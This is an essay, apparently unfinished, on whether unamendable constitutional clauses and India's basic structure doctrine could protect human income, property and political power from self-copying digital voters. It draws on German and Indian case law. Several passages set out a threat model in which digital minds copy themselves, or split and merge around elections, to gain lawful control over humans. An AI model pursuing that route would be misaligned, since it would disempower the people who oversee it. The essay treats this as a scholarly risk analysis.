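# Eternity clauses, unamendable provisions and the basic structure doctrine as protection for human entitlements

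## How amendment thresholds work and what copying does to them

An unamendable provision, also known as an eternity clause, is a passage of a constitution that no amendment may change. Germany's constitution has the best-known one. India's constitution has no such clause, but in 1973 its Supreme Court adopted a similar limit, the basic structure doctrine, which bars amendments that would destroy the constitution's essential features. Both are forms of entrenchment, which makes a legal rule harder to change than ordinary law.

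Lawyers designed these devices to restrain human majorities, but they might also protect human entitlements, meaning legal claims reserved to humans, such as a share of income, property, territory or political power. The threat would come from digital minds, which run on computers and might have interests of their own. They include emulated human brains. If digital minds could vote and anyone could copy them, a single constituency might grow large enough to win any vote. Constitutional scholars mostly wrote about human voters, so applying their work to digital minds is largely inference.

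### Ordinary laws, amendments and rules beyond amendment

A legislature usually makes ordinary law by simple majority, more than half of the votes cast. In a 100-seat parliament, 51 votes are enough to raise the income tax from 20% to 25% and to lower it again the next year. A constitution ranks above ordinary law, and in nearly every country lawmakers can change it only through a more demanding procedure. The United States used its procedure in 1971 to pass the Twenty-sixth Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18 and so changed the electorate rule, the rule that decides who counts as a voter and with what weight.

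Amending a constitution often requires a supermajority, a share of votes above one half. For the Twenty-sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, two thirds of each house of Congress had to propose the text and three quarters of the states had to ratify it. No share of votes is enough to change an unamendable provision. William Penn's 1701 charter for the colony of Pennsylvania used both kinds of protection. The governor and six sevenths of the Assembly could together change most of it, but the article on liberty of conscience was to stand "without any Alteration, inviolably for ever".

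The charter lasted 75 years, until Pennsylvanians made a new constitution in 1776 instead of amending it. Lawyers distinguish the amending power, which is the authority to change a constitution by its own procedure, from constituent power, which is the authority, usually ascribed to the people, to make a new one.

A supermajority requirement protects a minority by giving it a veto. Where an amendment needs two thirds of the votes, any group with more than a third can stop it. The protection depends on the group keeping that share. Human groups can usually expect to do so over a few elections, because populations grow by a percent or two a year, newborns wait 18 years to vote, and immigrants wait for citizenship.

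### Voters who can be copied

Digital minds would not be bound by that pace. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and quickly. As long as a digital mind earns more than its hardware costs, somebody has a reason to build more hardware and run more copies. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of one lifetime. A copied mind is also fully formed from the start, whereas a human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a baby who still has to grow up.

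Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds came to make up an enormous supermajority of the population, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over transfer payments and the system of property rights. The digital minds would gain this control without a coup, under rules that humans already regard as fair.

The copies may also serve someone else. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if humans could duplicate themselves, countries would adjust their constitutions so that elections were not decided by who could afford the most "voting-clones", for instance by making the copies share one vote. The owner of a digital mind is in the same position as someone who could buy such clones. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must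 either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the making of such minds. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary that opposes blanket bans on legal status for AI, concedes that if AI systems could vote, one firm could manufacture voters in huge numbers, and political power might then become concentrated in that firm.

Company law has a version of the same problem. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers what would happen if AI systems became legal persons with limited liability (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Because a new AI entity costs almost nothing to create, an owner could split one business into many thinly funded entities, which would make any capital requirement set per entity ineffective. Zucca is writing about who pays for accidents, but the same reasoning applies to votes,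 which the law also allocates per entity.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

Shulman and Bostrom do not calculate how much protection a supermajority would give. The sum is short. Suppose that *n* humans and *d* digital minds all vote, with one vote each, and that every digital mind favours an amendment which every human opposes. If the amendment needs a share *q* of the votes, it passes when

*d* / (*n* + *d*) ≥ *q*, which rearranges to *d* ≥ *qn* / (1 − *q*).

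The table applies this to a country of 100 million human voters and a digital bloc that starts with one million copies. The last column gives the largest digital bloc that a united human electorate could still outvote to pass its own amendment.

| Share required | Digital minds needed to pass an amendment alone | Doublings from one million | Largest digital bloc that humans can still outvote |
|---|---|---|---|
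| Two thirds | 200 million | 8 | 50 million |
| Three quarters | 300 million | 9 | 33 million |
| 99% | 9.9 billion | 14 | 1.01 million |

The bloc would have a simple majority after seven doublings. It would need eight to reach two thirds and 14 to reach 99%. These numbers are close because the threshold enters the formula as *q*/(1 − *q*), which is 2 at two thirds and 99 at 99%, while the bloc grows by repeated multiplication. A 99.9% threshold would require only about three more doublings. A larger human population does not help much either. Against eight billion human voters, the bloc would reach two thirds after 14 doublings instead of eight.

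The last column shows the problem with relying on a very high threshold, which obstructs humans as well as the digital bloc. The higher the threshold, the earlier humans have to act. Under a 99% rule, the bloc's first doubling, from one million to two million, is enough to stop humans from amending the constitution without digital consent. That includes any amendment to the electorate rule, which is the change they would most want to make.

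### What the calculation assumes

The numbers depend on equal votes, full turnout, bloc voting and enough hardware. Some of these assumptions make the humans' position look stronger than it would be. Some people don't vote. If 65 million of the 100 million humans vote and every copy does, the bloc needs 130 million members to reach two thirds, not 200 million. Humans also disagree. If a fifth of them side with the bloc and everyone votes, 140 million copies are enough.

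The formula is also based on individual votes, but most constitutions leave amendment at least partly to elected representatives. Where each district elects one member by simple majority, a bloc with slightly more than half of the voters in every district could win every seat. Little more than 100 million copies would then be enough to meet any supermajority requirement in the chamber, provided that they could register wherever they were needed.

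The result depends far more on whether the digital minds vote as a bloc. If only a share *b* of them back the amendment and the rest vote with the humans, the number required becomes *qn* / (*b* − *q*). With 90% loyalty, a two-thirds rule takes about 286 million digital minds instead of 200 million, which is a modest difference. Under a 99% rule, though, the same bloc never succeeds, however large it grows, because 10% of the digital minds vote against the amendment. A supermajority rule is therefore a weak obstacle to a large population unless its members disagree among themselves.

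Copying can produce the second kind. Bostrom and Shulman point out that copying an AI with non-indexical goals, meaning goals that make no reference to whoever holds them, yields agents with identical motivations. Copies of a mind that wants a certain party to win all want the same thing, whereas copies of a mind that wants to be rich are rivals, although they might still agree on a tax that only humans pay. Copies can also drift apart as they gather different experiences, and a population descended from many designs by many makers might disagree as much as a human one. The bloc need not be hostile. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who are motivated to uphold the norms that protect humans, and these minds would gain just as much voting power from their numbers.

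Hardware limits how quickly copying could add voters, but casting a ballot takes very little of it. A mind created only to vote could run for a few minutes, and the same machine could then run the next one. Unless the law required voters to have been running continuously for some period, far more minds could vote than the available computers could run at once.

Equal voting also requires that voters can be counted. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems could be persons in John Rawls's political philosophy, observes that "one person, one vote" assumes that people are separate and easy to count. If an AI system can make equivalent copies of itself and later merge with them, it is unclear how many persons it is. It could presumably split just before an election and merge again just after.

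### Where things stand in 2026

No jurisdiction is known to let AI systems vote. AI Frontiers reports that they are not legal persons in the United States, and that four states (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) have passed laws to keep it that way. Moves in the other direction have so far concerned business. Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think that almost any rights for AI would lead towards the disempowerment of humans. In *The Rights Monster*, they call the current legal position unstable and cite Delaware, which is exploring a type of company that an AI agent would run entirely. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) notes that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times* in June.

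*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents a case for letting digital people own property, make contracts and sue, because such rights could prevent massive harms and injustices. These rights fall well short of the right to vote, but they may not be politically neutral. The paper also warns that some rights would make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

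Pressure to give AIs the vote would probably come from moral argument. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI with the cognitive make-up of an ordinary adult human. Emma lives under the same laws and economic rules as everyone else, so she appears to have much the same interest in shaping them. Yet she cannot vote, and she may not even express political views because her maker does not want to annoy its customers. *Artificial Persons* goes further by not requiring sentience. On its reading of Rawls, a being is a person if it has a sense of justice and can form and pursue its own idea of a good life, and an AI with both capacities would be entitled to full political enfranchisement. The paper holds that no present system has both. It also doubts that existing principles of justice could be applied to such persons unchanged, so one vote per copy does not follow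 from its argument.

The most detailed evidence on when digital minds might exist comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters in February and March 2025. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a human's capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median respondent put the chance that such minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median chance that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

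The answers about growth bear more directly on thresholds. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040. They estimated how long the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would take to match that of a given number of humans. The medians were two years for a million humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. If these figures are treated as head counts, the number of digital minds would double about ten times in the three years between a million and a billion, and about twice a year after that. On that schedule, a bloc of one million would reach two thirds of the electorate in about two and a half years and 99% in about five.

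That reading is rough, because one unusual mind might have far more welfare capacity than a human does but still count as one voter. The averages were also much longer than the medians (89 years for the billion mark, even excluding those who answered "never"), because a minority expected slow growth. Respondents named many things that could slow it, including shortages of chips, capital and energy, weak demand, and government limits on production. Others expected that there would instead already be enough computers to run many copies on the day the first digital mind appears. One participant assumed that each mind would need about as much computation as a human brain, and thought there might by then be enough for a trillion of them. Two hundred million voters would need a five-thousandth of that.

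Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds likely or important. Their respondents also expected much less change in law than in technology. Most expected a sizable number of digital minds to claim subjective experience or to ask for legal protection or civil rights, but they expected public support for full civil rights to remain limited in the first decade. If the respondents are right, large digital populations would arrive before any decision to let them vote, and humans would still control the amending power in the meantime.

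### What humans could lose

Income is the most exposed entitlement. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which copying drives wages down towards the cost of running a machine, which is too little for a human to live on, so people depend on transfers such as a universal basic income. If digital minds have an equal claim to that income, equal payments would fall below what keeps a human alive. Payments based on benefit would go mostly to digital minds, since the money that buys one human a day of life might buy a digital mind a year. This could happen without any amendment. When digital minds have just enough votes to meet a two-thirds amendment threshold, humans already collect only a third of any fund that the state divides equally per head.

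Property comes next, because most rules of ownership and taxation are ordinary law, which whoever controls the legislature can rewrite. Territory is less secure than it looks, since Bostrom and Shulman expect nearly all future resources and population to be in outer space, where existing borders and titles settle few claims. They tentatively suggest reserving perhaps 10% of all accessible wealth and natural resources for present-day humanity, a promise that would have to survive a very long series of votes. The other entitlements depend on political power, because a majority that controls the rules on voter eligibility can decide whose votes count next time.

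If no percentage threshold can protect these entitlements when voters can be copied, could humans keep them by putting them beyond every vote, either in a constitution's text or through the courts? Would humans instead need a separate vote of their own, or a limit on who is counted? Or should a constitution refuse to entrench one group's advantage at all?

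## The case for an unamendable text: Germany's Article 79(3)

A voting bloc that can copy itself can outgrow almost any percentage threshold for amendment. An unamendable provision has no such threshold, so its protection does not depend on vote counts. It also spares humans the deadlock of a 99% rule, because it locks only the matters it lists and leaves the rest of the constitution open to ordinary amendment.

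A written clause also gives advance notice. If humans adopted one before digital minds could vote, the makers of those minds would know from the start that no number of votes could lawfully win them the protected share, so they would have less reason to create digital voters. Digital minds that became citizens later would not lose anything they had held. Courts and scholars have considered such clauses with human voters in mind, so any claim about how one would work against a digital majority is an inference.

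Finally, judges can better justify reviewing amendments when the constitution's text protects some provisions. Garlicki and Roznai, in *Introduction*, a 2019 editorial on unamendability in Europe, observe that where a constitution expressly ranks some of its own rules above others, a court that reviews amendments is arguably following the constitution's original logic. How far the judges should defer to parliament remains open. The democratic objection is strongest where the text contains no such ranking, because judges then overrule the largest majorities in politics on the basis of a general concept such as "basic structure".

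Critics have also found the device illogical. They ask how an amendment can be unconstitutional when it becomes part of the constitution, and they point out that the later of two conflicting rules of equal rank normally prevails. Roznai (2017), in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*, answers that the original text and an amendment do not have equal rank. The original text comes from the people's constituent power, whereas the amending body holds only a delegated power, as a trustee. An amendment that breaks the terms of that trust gives way to the original text, much as an ordinary law gives way to the constitution.

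### What Article 79 allows and forbids

Article 79 of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, governs amendments. Its first paragraph requires every amendment to change the constitution's wording expressly. Under the Weimar Constitution of 1919, parliament had often used a two-thirds majority to pass laws that departed from the constitution without altering its text, so nobody could learn the actual rules by reading it.

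Under Article 79(2), an amendment needs two thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. That means 420 of 630 members and 46 of 69 votes. There is no referendum. The Bundestag majority is calculated from all members, including those absent. Germany's approval of a European patent court required these majorities, and in 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court annulled it because only about 35 Bundestag members had been present, although all of them had voted in favour.

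Paragraph 3 then removes certain matters from the reach of any majority:

- the division of the federation into states (*Länder*)
- the states' participation, in principle, in making federal law
- the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20.

Article 1 opens with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable," in the translation in the Legislationline database. It also acknowledges human rights and makes the basic rights in the articles that follow binding on all three branches of government. Article 20 establishes a democratic and social federal state, derives all state authority from the people and binds government to the law.

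Article 79(3) protects principles, and the arrangements that carry them out can change. In 1952 three south-western states merged to form Baden-Württemberg. The clause did not prevent the merger, even though three states ceased to exist, because the federation still consisted of states.

The clause makes only a short list of matters unamendable, which evidently leaves room for a great deal of ordinary change. *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (Garoupa and Botelho, 2021) compared the rules of 37 countries in and around the European Union as they stood in 2018. It scored procedural hurdles and limits on content separately, and Germany was in the top group on both. Yet *Constitutional Narcissism on the Couch of Psychoanalysis* (Botelho, 2019) reports that Germany had amended its constitution more than fifty times by 2019, compared with seven amendments in Portugal and two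 in Spain, whose constitutions date from the 1970s.

### What the clause could have stopped in 1933

The drafters of the 1949 Basic Law had the Enabling Act in mind. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the Weimar parliament, voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. Police had arrested many opposition members or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. The government nevertheless presented the act as a constitutional amendment passed by the required two thirds. The 444 votes came to 69% of all 647 members, so the act would also have met the Bundestag's stricter current requirement of two thirds of all members.

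A clause like Article 79(3) would have made the Enabling Act unlawful no matter how many legislators voted for it. The Act let the executive make laws and removed the limits on what it could enact, which is incompatible with the principles of democracy and the rule of law. Judges and civil servants who told themselves that they were obeying valid law would have lost that excuse.

The clause could not have prevented the dictatorship. Much of the repression never took the form of an amendment. The decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire, in February 1933, rested on the president's emergency powers, which a limit on amendments does not restrict. The government also had the police and the stormtroopers. The drafters understood this. Thomas Dehler, who became West Germany's first justice minister, told colleagues that the clause would merely deny a future dictatorship its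 "mask of legality". According to Roznai, the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen made the more general point that a rule may validly declare itself unrepealable, but that this cannot save it once people stop obeying it.

This history is relevant to digital minds because a bar on lawful change is aimed at the kind of takeover that Shulman and Bostrom describe, one that breaks no rules. If digital minds were prepared to ignore the constitution, the bar would give humans little more than a legal ground for refusing to cooperate.

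### How the court has read it

The Federal Constitutional Court has heard several challenges to amendments and has construed the clause narrowly from the start. In 1968 parliament amended Article 10, which protects the privacy of letters and telephone calls. The new text allowed surveillance that the state need never disclose to its target, and allowed a body appointed by parliament to review it instead of the courts. On 15 December 1970 five of eight judges upheld the amendment. They read Article 79(3) as preventing a majority from abolishing the constitutional order in substance by formally legal means. On their reading, parliament could still modify even elementary principles if it did so in keeping with the system as a whole. However, the court struck down part of the statute implementing the amendment, because it ruled out telling people about the surveillance even when this could no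 longer do any harm.

Three judges dissented. They thought secret surveillance without access to a court treated the citizen as a mere object of the state, and that the clause should guard against the early stages of such a development as well as its final stage.

Two rulings from the 1990s concern entitlements more directly. The treaty that unified Germany in 1990 amended the constitution to bar owners from reclaiming land that the authorities in the Soviet zone had seized between 1945 and 1949. The court upheld this amendment in 1991 but said that equal treatment called for some compensation. In 1993 parliament sharply restricted the constitutional right to asylum. The court upheld the restriction in 1996 and added that an amendment could abolish the right altogether.

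The fullest discussion of Article 79(3) is in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004*. In 1998 parliament had amended Article 13, on the inviolability of the home, to let the police bug private homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. Several private citizens complained that the amendment violated human dignity, which Article 1 guarantees and Article 79(3) protects from amendment.

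The majority agreed that dignity protects a core of private life that the state may never invade, and that this protection cannot be balanced against other interests, however grave the crime. They held that bugging a home does not always reach this core, since a conversation about crimes already committed falls outside it. The amendment's text did not protect the core, but it only authorised parliament to pass surveillance laws, and in the majority's view it had to be read together with the rest of the constitution, including Article 1. Read that way, the amendment authorised only laws that left the core alone, so it was valid.

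The court did, however, declare parts of the surveillance statute unconstitutional. It held that the statute had to bar the police from listening when a suspect was alone or with close family, unless there were specific signs that the conversation would concern crime. If the police came upon intimate matters by accident, they had to stop listening and delete the recording. The statute did not guarantee all of this, so the court gave parliament until 30 June 2005 to repair it.

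Justices Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt agreed about the statute but would have annulled the amendment as well. They argued that nobody can know whether a conversation behind closed doors is intimate without first intruding on it by listening. Their legal objection was that judges may not rescue an amendment by reading into it safeguards that parliament left out. In their view, an amendment must be taken literally and measured against the protected principles, or the clause cannot prevent a "gradual chipping away" at them. They thought this process was already past "the beginnings" and that the task now was to resist "a bitter ending".

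The disagreement matters for human entitlements because a parliament that wanted to reduce them could do so gradually rather than abolish them in one vote. On the court majority's reading, each cut would stand if the judges could interpret it acceptably. The dissenters would stop the first cut, but their approach would leave parliament much less room to adapt the law to new circumstances. Garlicki and Roznai concede that it is doubtful whether courts can use limits on amendment against a series of small changes, none of which is serious by itself.

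The court was firmer about European integration in its ruling of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, which enlarged the powers of the European Union. It upheld Germany's approval of the treaty, but found that the accompanying statute gave the two chambers too little say in how the Union used those powers. It also held that Article 79(3) protects Germany's constitutional identity, which no majority in parliament may give up. Only the German people could decide to enter a European federal state. Until then, Germany must keep enough room to make its own democratic decisions on matters such as criminal law, the use of force, taxing and spending, welfare and education. A digital majority could use this passage against humans by arguing that an unalterable human share of public revenue takes decisions about taxing and spending away from the voters.

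The clause has since had some effect in individual cases. In December 2015 the court relied on the protected core of dignity to overturn an order extraditing a man to Italy, where he had been convicted in his absence. The court has remained lenient towards amendments, and upheld another in January 2024, in a case about state funding for the far-right party formerly called the NPD.

No amendment is known to have been annulled under Article 79(3) from 1949 to late 2026. This could be because parliament avoided amendments it expected the court to annul, which would mean the clause has worked as a deterrent, or because the court reads the clause so narrowly that almost any amendment passes. The clause has not yet been tested against a majority that openly wanted to abolish what it protects.

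### What it would do for a human entitlement

In *1 BvR 2378/98; 1 BvR 1084/99* (2004), Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) applied the general rule that Article 79(3) is "an exceptional provision which must be narrowly construed", in Tony Weir's translation. An amendment may "modify, limit or even abolish basic rights" as long as it leaves the principles of Articles 1 and 20 unaffected. Human dignity is the only basic right that the clause protects as such.

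The constitution's guarantee of property is therefore amendable. If a digital supermajority changed it so that the state could tax human landowners out of their land, the landowners would have to show that the change violated their dignity or one of the Article 20 principles. The landowners of 1991 could not get their land back on those grounds, even though it had once been theirs. Bostrom and Shulman's 10% reserve for humanity would be even harder to derive from dignity.

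Income is partly protected. In 2010 the court held that dignity, together with the principle of the social state, entitles everyone in need to the minimum required for a decent existence. It said that parliament decides the amount but cannot take the entitlement away. Article 79(3) protects both principles, so an amendment that abolished the minimum would probably be void. That would help humans if equal payments became too small to live on, because a minimum based on need would give a human more than a digital mind that runs on a few cents of electricity. It would not entitle humans to anything above the minimum, however rich the digital economy became.

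Article 79(3) protects territory only by preserving Germany's division into states, which guarantees little to any particular state, as the merger of 1952 showed. Ukraine's constitution goes further and bars amendments that violate the country's territorial indivisibility, but a limit on amendments could not stop Russia's army, and Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

Political power is the entitlement for which Article 79(3)'s protection is hardest to determine. Article 20 derives state authority from "the people" but does not require that most of them, or any of them, be human. Entrenched democracy could protect a human share of power or prohibit it, depending on principles that the court has applied to foreign voters and to the NPD.

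Humans who wanted a particular share of income, land or votes would therefore have to name it in the clause rather than rely on a general principle. Portugal shows that even matters named in such detail can be removed. Its 1976 constitution, written after the revolution of 1974, listed fifteen unamendable matters, including the collectivisation of the main means of production, land and natural resources. Botelho describes the drafters' aim as a classless society. After Portugal joined the European Communities in 1986, its politicians found the economic commitments a hindrance. They removed them by an ordinary amendment in 1989, without major disagreement among politicians, scholars or judges.

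A fixed share of income for humans would also be an economic programme. A later majority, which might not be human, might find it as outdated as the Portuguese found collectivisation in 1989.

### Repealing the clause first

Portugal's politicians exploited a gap in most such provisions, which protect a list of matters but do not include themselves on it. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, but it does not expressly forbid an amendment that deletes Article 79(3). A majority could therefore delete the clause first and then change what it had protected.

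The Nazi government also overrode a limit in its own Enabling Act, which had exempted the Reichsrat, the chamber of the states, from the cabinet's new powers. In January 1934 a one-party Reichstag passed another act that let the cabinet make new constitutional law, and two weeks later the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat.

Roznai distinguishes three views on whether a majority may first repeal an unamendable clause and then change what it protected. Some lawyers accept the two steps as valid. Others would allow both changes in a single act, because the outcome is the same. Roznai rejects both views and argues that judges should treat every unamendable clause as implicitly protecting itself. Otherwise a majority could do indirectly what it may not do directly, which Roznai calls a "fraud upon the constitution", and the clause would be nearly meaningless. Most German scholars take the same view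 of Article 79(3).

The answer is persuasive, but it weakens the case for written text. Judges have to infer the most important protection, so the clause depends on the kind of unwritten limit that a text was supposed to make unnecessary. A drafter can avoid this by stating that the clause itself cannot be amended. Enforcing the clause also requires someone to bring a case. Nobody asked a court to review the Portuguese amendment of 1989, whereas private citizens challenged the German amendment of 1998. A constitution written to protect humans would presumably need to give every one of them the right to bring such a challenge.

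Roznai grants that even a removable clause has some value, because removing it adds a stage to the procedure and forces a public debate about the protected matter. Politicians may also hesitate to repeal something that the constitution calls permanent. These restraints work on people who care how their actions look to others, so they would work on a digital electorate only if it also cared about that.

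If only the people's constituent power can bind the amending power, then a parliament cannot create an unamendable rule by amendment. Roznai accepts that the amending power may later remove whatever it has inserted. No existing constitution contains a human entitlement of the kind at issue here. Suppose that the Bundestag and Bundesrat added one to Article 79(3) in 2030, with the required two thirds. On Roznai's theory, a digital bloc that controlled two thirds of both chambers in 2040 could lawfully delete it, despite the words "shall be inadmissible". To bind later majorities, humans would have to write the entitlement into a new constitution before digital minds had a say in making it.

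In 1884, French republicans in parliament amended the constitutional laws of 1875 to declare that no revision could change the republican form of government. In July 1940, after the German invasion, parliament voted by 569 to 80 to let Marshal Pétain draw up a new constitution, and no court had the power to intervene. An authoritarian regime replaced the republic.

An amendment may still be worth having as a stopgap, and a majority that expects to lose its votes can pass one first. The outgoing Bundestag did this in March 2025, when it loosened the constitution's limits on public debt. In the newly elected Bundestag, due to meet within days, two opposition parties together held more than a third of the seats and could have blocked the change. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to stop the vote. Humans could do the same for as long as they held two thirds of the seats.

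### Other written cores

Clauses like Germany's have become common. Botelho cites Roznai's finding that 212 of 742 national constitutions, or 28%, include or once included an unamendable provision. That total covers constitutions no longer in force, so it understates how common these provisions have become. By Roznai's count, the share rose from 17% of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944 to 27% of those from 1945 to 1988 and 53% of those from 1989 to 2013. At the end of 2015, 19 of the 57 constitutions in force in Europe and post-communist Central Asia had such a provision. Drafters there have most often protected the republican form of government, which in practice rules out restoring a monarchy.

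Some courts have enforced these clauses more strictly than Germany's has. Garoupa and Botelho name Turkey and the Czech Republic as countries where judges have invalidated amendments for violating an explicit clause. The Czech constitution forbids any change to the essential requirements of a democratic state governed by the rule of law. In 2009 the Czech parliament passed a one-time constitutional act that shortened its own term to allow early elections, and the Constitutional Court annulled it. Politicians of several parties had wanted those elections, and the act threatened no dictatorship, so willing judges can base a strict ruling on a vaguely worded clause. Their willingness depends on who appoints them. Garlicki and Roznai cite the Turkish constitutional scholar Ergun Özbudun, who holds that Turkey's court became much more restrained about amendments as the governing party gained control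 of the judiciary.

The United States has a different kind of rule that comes closer to what humans would need. Under Article V of its constitution, no amendment may deprive a state of its equal suffrage in the Senate without that state's consent. Every state has two senators, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many as California, with about 39 million. The rule protects a definite share of political power for named holders, regardless of population, and leaves judges little to interpret. California would still have two senators however many digital voters settled there.

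The rule is not absolute, because a state may agree to give up its equal suffrage in the Senate. The text also does not expressly prevent an amendment that deletes the rule from Article V. A majority might even keep each state's two Senate votes but transfer the Senate's powers to another body.

The larger weakness for humans is that the equal share of Senate seats belongs to a state, and so is controlled by whoever can vote there. If one million AI copies could register to vote in Wyoming, they would outnumber its human residents. They could elect both of its senators, and could also consent on Wyoming's behalf to the loss of its equal share.

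## The case for limits found by judges: India's basic structure doctrine

The best argument for implied limits, which judges infer although no text states them, is that nobody can list every attack in advance, but a judge can recognise one when it comes. The drafters who guaranteed US states equal suffrage in the Senate had no reason in 1787 to think about voters who could multiply by copying. Someone drafting such a rule today could close that gap, but attackers would then look for another.

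In August 1975 India's Parliament amended the constitution to declare the prime minister's own election valid, regardless of any court ruling. Few drafters would have thought to forbid such an amendment. Within three months the Supreme Court struck down the declaration because it violated the constitution's basic structure.

Roznai (2017), in *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments*, argues that a delegated power to amend is limited even where the constitution states no limits. The amending body may not destroy the constitution or remove the principles that give it its identity, since that would replace the constitution instead of amending it. The body must also act in good faith, so it may not use the form of an amendment to decide an individual case. Roznai illustrates these unwritten limits with an image from the nineteenth-century American judge Thomas Cooley, who wrote that a fruit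 grower need not forbid the servants to graft poisonous sumac onto the apple trees.

A constitution written in 2026 might say nothing about minds that merge, or that are run for ten minutes just to cast a ballot. Judges with powers like those of India's Supreme Court could still ask whether an amendment about such minds had destroyed an essential part of the constitution. This is an inference, since the Indian cases all concern human voters and human property.

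### Landlords against Parliament, 1951 to 1973

India's constitution, in force since 1950, is fairly easy to amend. Most changes need the votes of a majority of all members in each house of Parliament and two thirds of those voting. Some also need the approval of half the state legislatures. Article 13(2) forbids the state to make any "law" that takes away or abridges the fundamental rights, which at first included a right to property. The early cases depended on whether an amendment counted as such a law.

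The disputes arose when state governments tried to break up large estates and landlords went to court to stop them. A propertied minority was asking judges to protect its holdings from an elected majority, much as human landowners might one day seek protection from digital voters. Parliament responded in 1951 with the First Amendment, which created the Ninth Schedule, a list of laws that no court could annul for violating fundamental rights. The schedule began with 13 land-reform laws.

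In *Shankari Prasad* (1951), five judges unanimously upheld the First Amendment. According to Chief Justice Sikri's summary in the Supreme Court of India's *Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalvaru and Ors v. State of Kerala and Anr* (1973), they argued that Parliament makes ordinary law under its legislative power and amendments under its constituent power, and that Article 13 restricts only ordinary law.

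The Seventeenth Amendment added 44 more laws to the schedule in 1964. The Supreme Court of India upheld it later that year in *Sajjan Singh*, holding that the amending power included the power to take fundamental rights away. Two of the five judges agreed with the result but doubted the reasoning. Justice Hidayatullah found it hard to believe that the rights were "the play-things of a special majority". Justice Mudholkar asked whether changing a "basic feature" of the constitution was amending it or, in effect, rewriting part of it.

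In *I. C. Golaknath & Ors. v. State of Punjab & Anrs* (1967), landowners asked the Supreme Court of India to strike down the Seventeenth Amendment, which shielded land-reform laws in Punjab and Mysore. Six of the eleven judges accepted their argument that an amendment is a law under Article 13(2), so Parliament could not abridge fundamental rights by amending the constitution, even by a unanimous vote of both houses. But annulling the earlier amendments would have thrown years of land redistribution into chaos, so the main opinion applied the new rule only to future amendments, a technique called prospective overruling. The land laws therefore stood, and the landowners lost. The main opinion left open whether Parliament could change the constitution's "fundamental structure".

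Indira Gandhi's Congress party then won 352 of 518 seats in the 1971 general election, with about 44% of the vote. Now holding two thirds of the lower house, the government set out to reverse *Golaknath*. The Twenty-fourth Amendment stated that Article 13 did not apply to amendments. The Twenty-fifth stopped courts from asking whether the state had paid enough for property it took. It also added Article 31C, which shielded laws meant to spread wealth from challenges based on equality and certain freedoms. If such a law contained a declaration that it served this purpose, no court could examine whether it did. The Twenty-ninth added two Kerala land laws to the Ninth Schedule.

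Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, had already gone to court over the state's land reforms and now also challenged the amendments. Thirteen judges heard the case. Sikri records the government's position that Parliament could use its amending power to abolish free speech, or even replace democracy with one-party rule, as long as it did not repeal the constitution outright.

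On 24 April 1973 the court ruled by seven votes to six that Parliament may amend any article, including those on fundamental rights, but may not alter the constitution's basic structure. It overruled *Golaknath* and upheld almost everything the government had done, annulling only the part of Article 31C that let a declaration prevent court review. The amendment that shielded the Kerala land laws survived, so the ruling did little for the land of Kesavananda's monastery.

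Justice Khanna cast the deciding vote. He argued that to "amend" a constitution means to change it while the old one survives and keeps its identity. A later ruling compared this to amending a pleading in court, which a party may correct but may not turn into its opposite.

According to a law report's summary of the Supreme Court of India (1973) decision, seven judges found that Parliament could not alter the basic structure, while a different group of seven found that the amending power had no implied limits. Khanna, whose vote decided the case, belonged to both groups. He therefore based the doctrine on a reading of the constitution's text, although other countries know it as the leading example of an implied limit.

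Justice Jaganmohan Reddy, also in the majority, objected to the breadth of Article 31C. In the Supreme Court of India's *His Holiness Kesavananda Bharati Sripada Galvaru v. State of Kerala* (1973), he asked why a law that took over a factory should also remove its workers' right to form unions. He added that people who received redistributed land would be no safer than those who lost it, because the next law could take it from them with the same immunity. Digital minds that helped strip humans of their property might later be just as vulnerable.

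### The doctrine against an emergency government

In June 1975 a High Court set aside Indira Gandhi's election to Parliament because of corrupt practices in the campaign. Her government declared a state of emergency, detained opponents and passed the Thirty-ninth Amendment. The amendment provided that her election "shall continue to be valid in all respects" and required the Supreme Court to decide any pending appeal accordingly (quoted in *I.R. Coelho (Dead) by LRs. v. State of Tamil Nadu*, Supreme Court of India, 2007).

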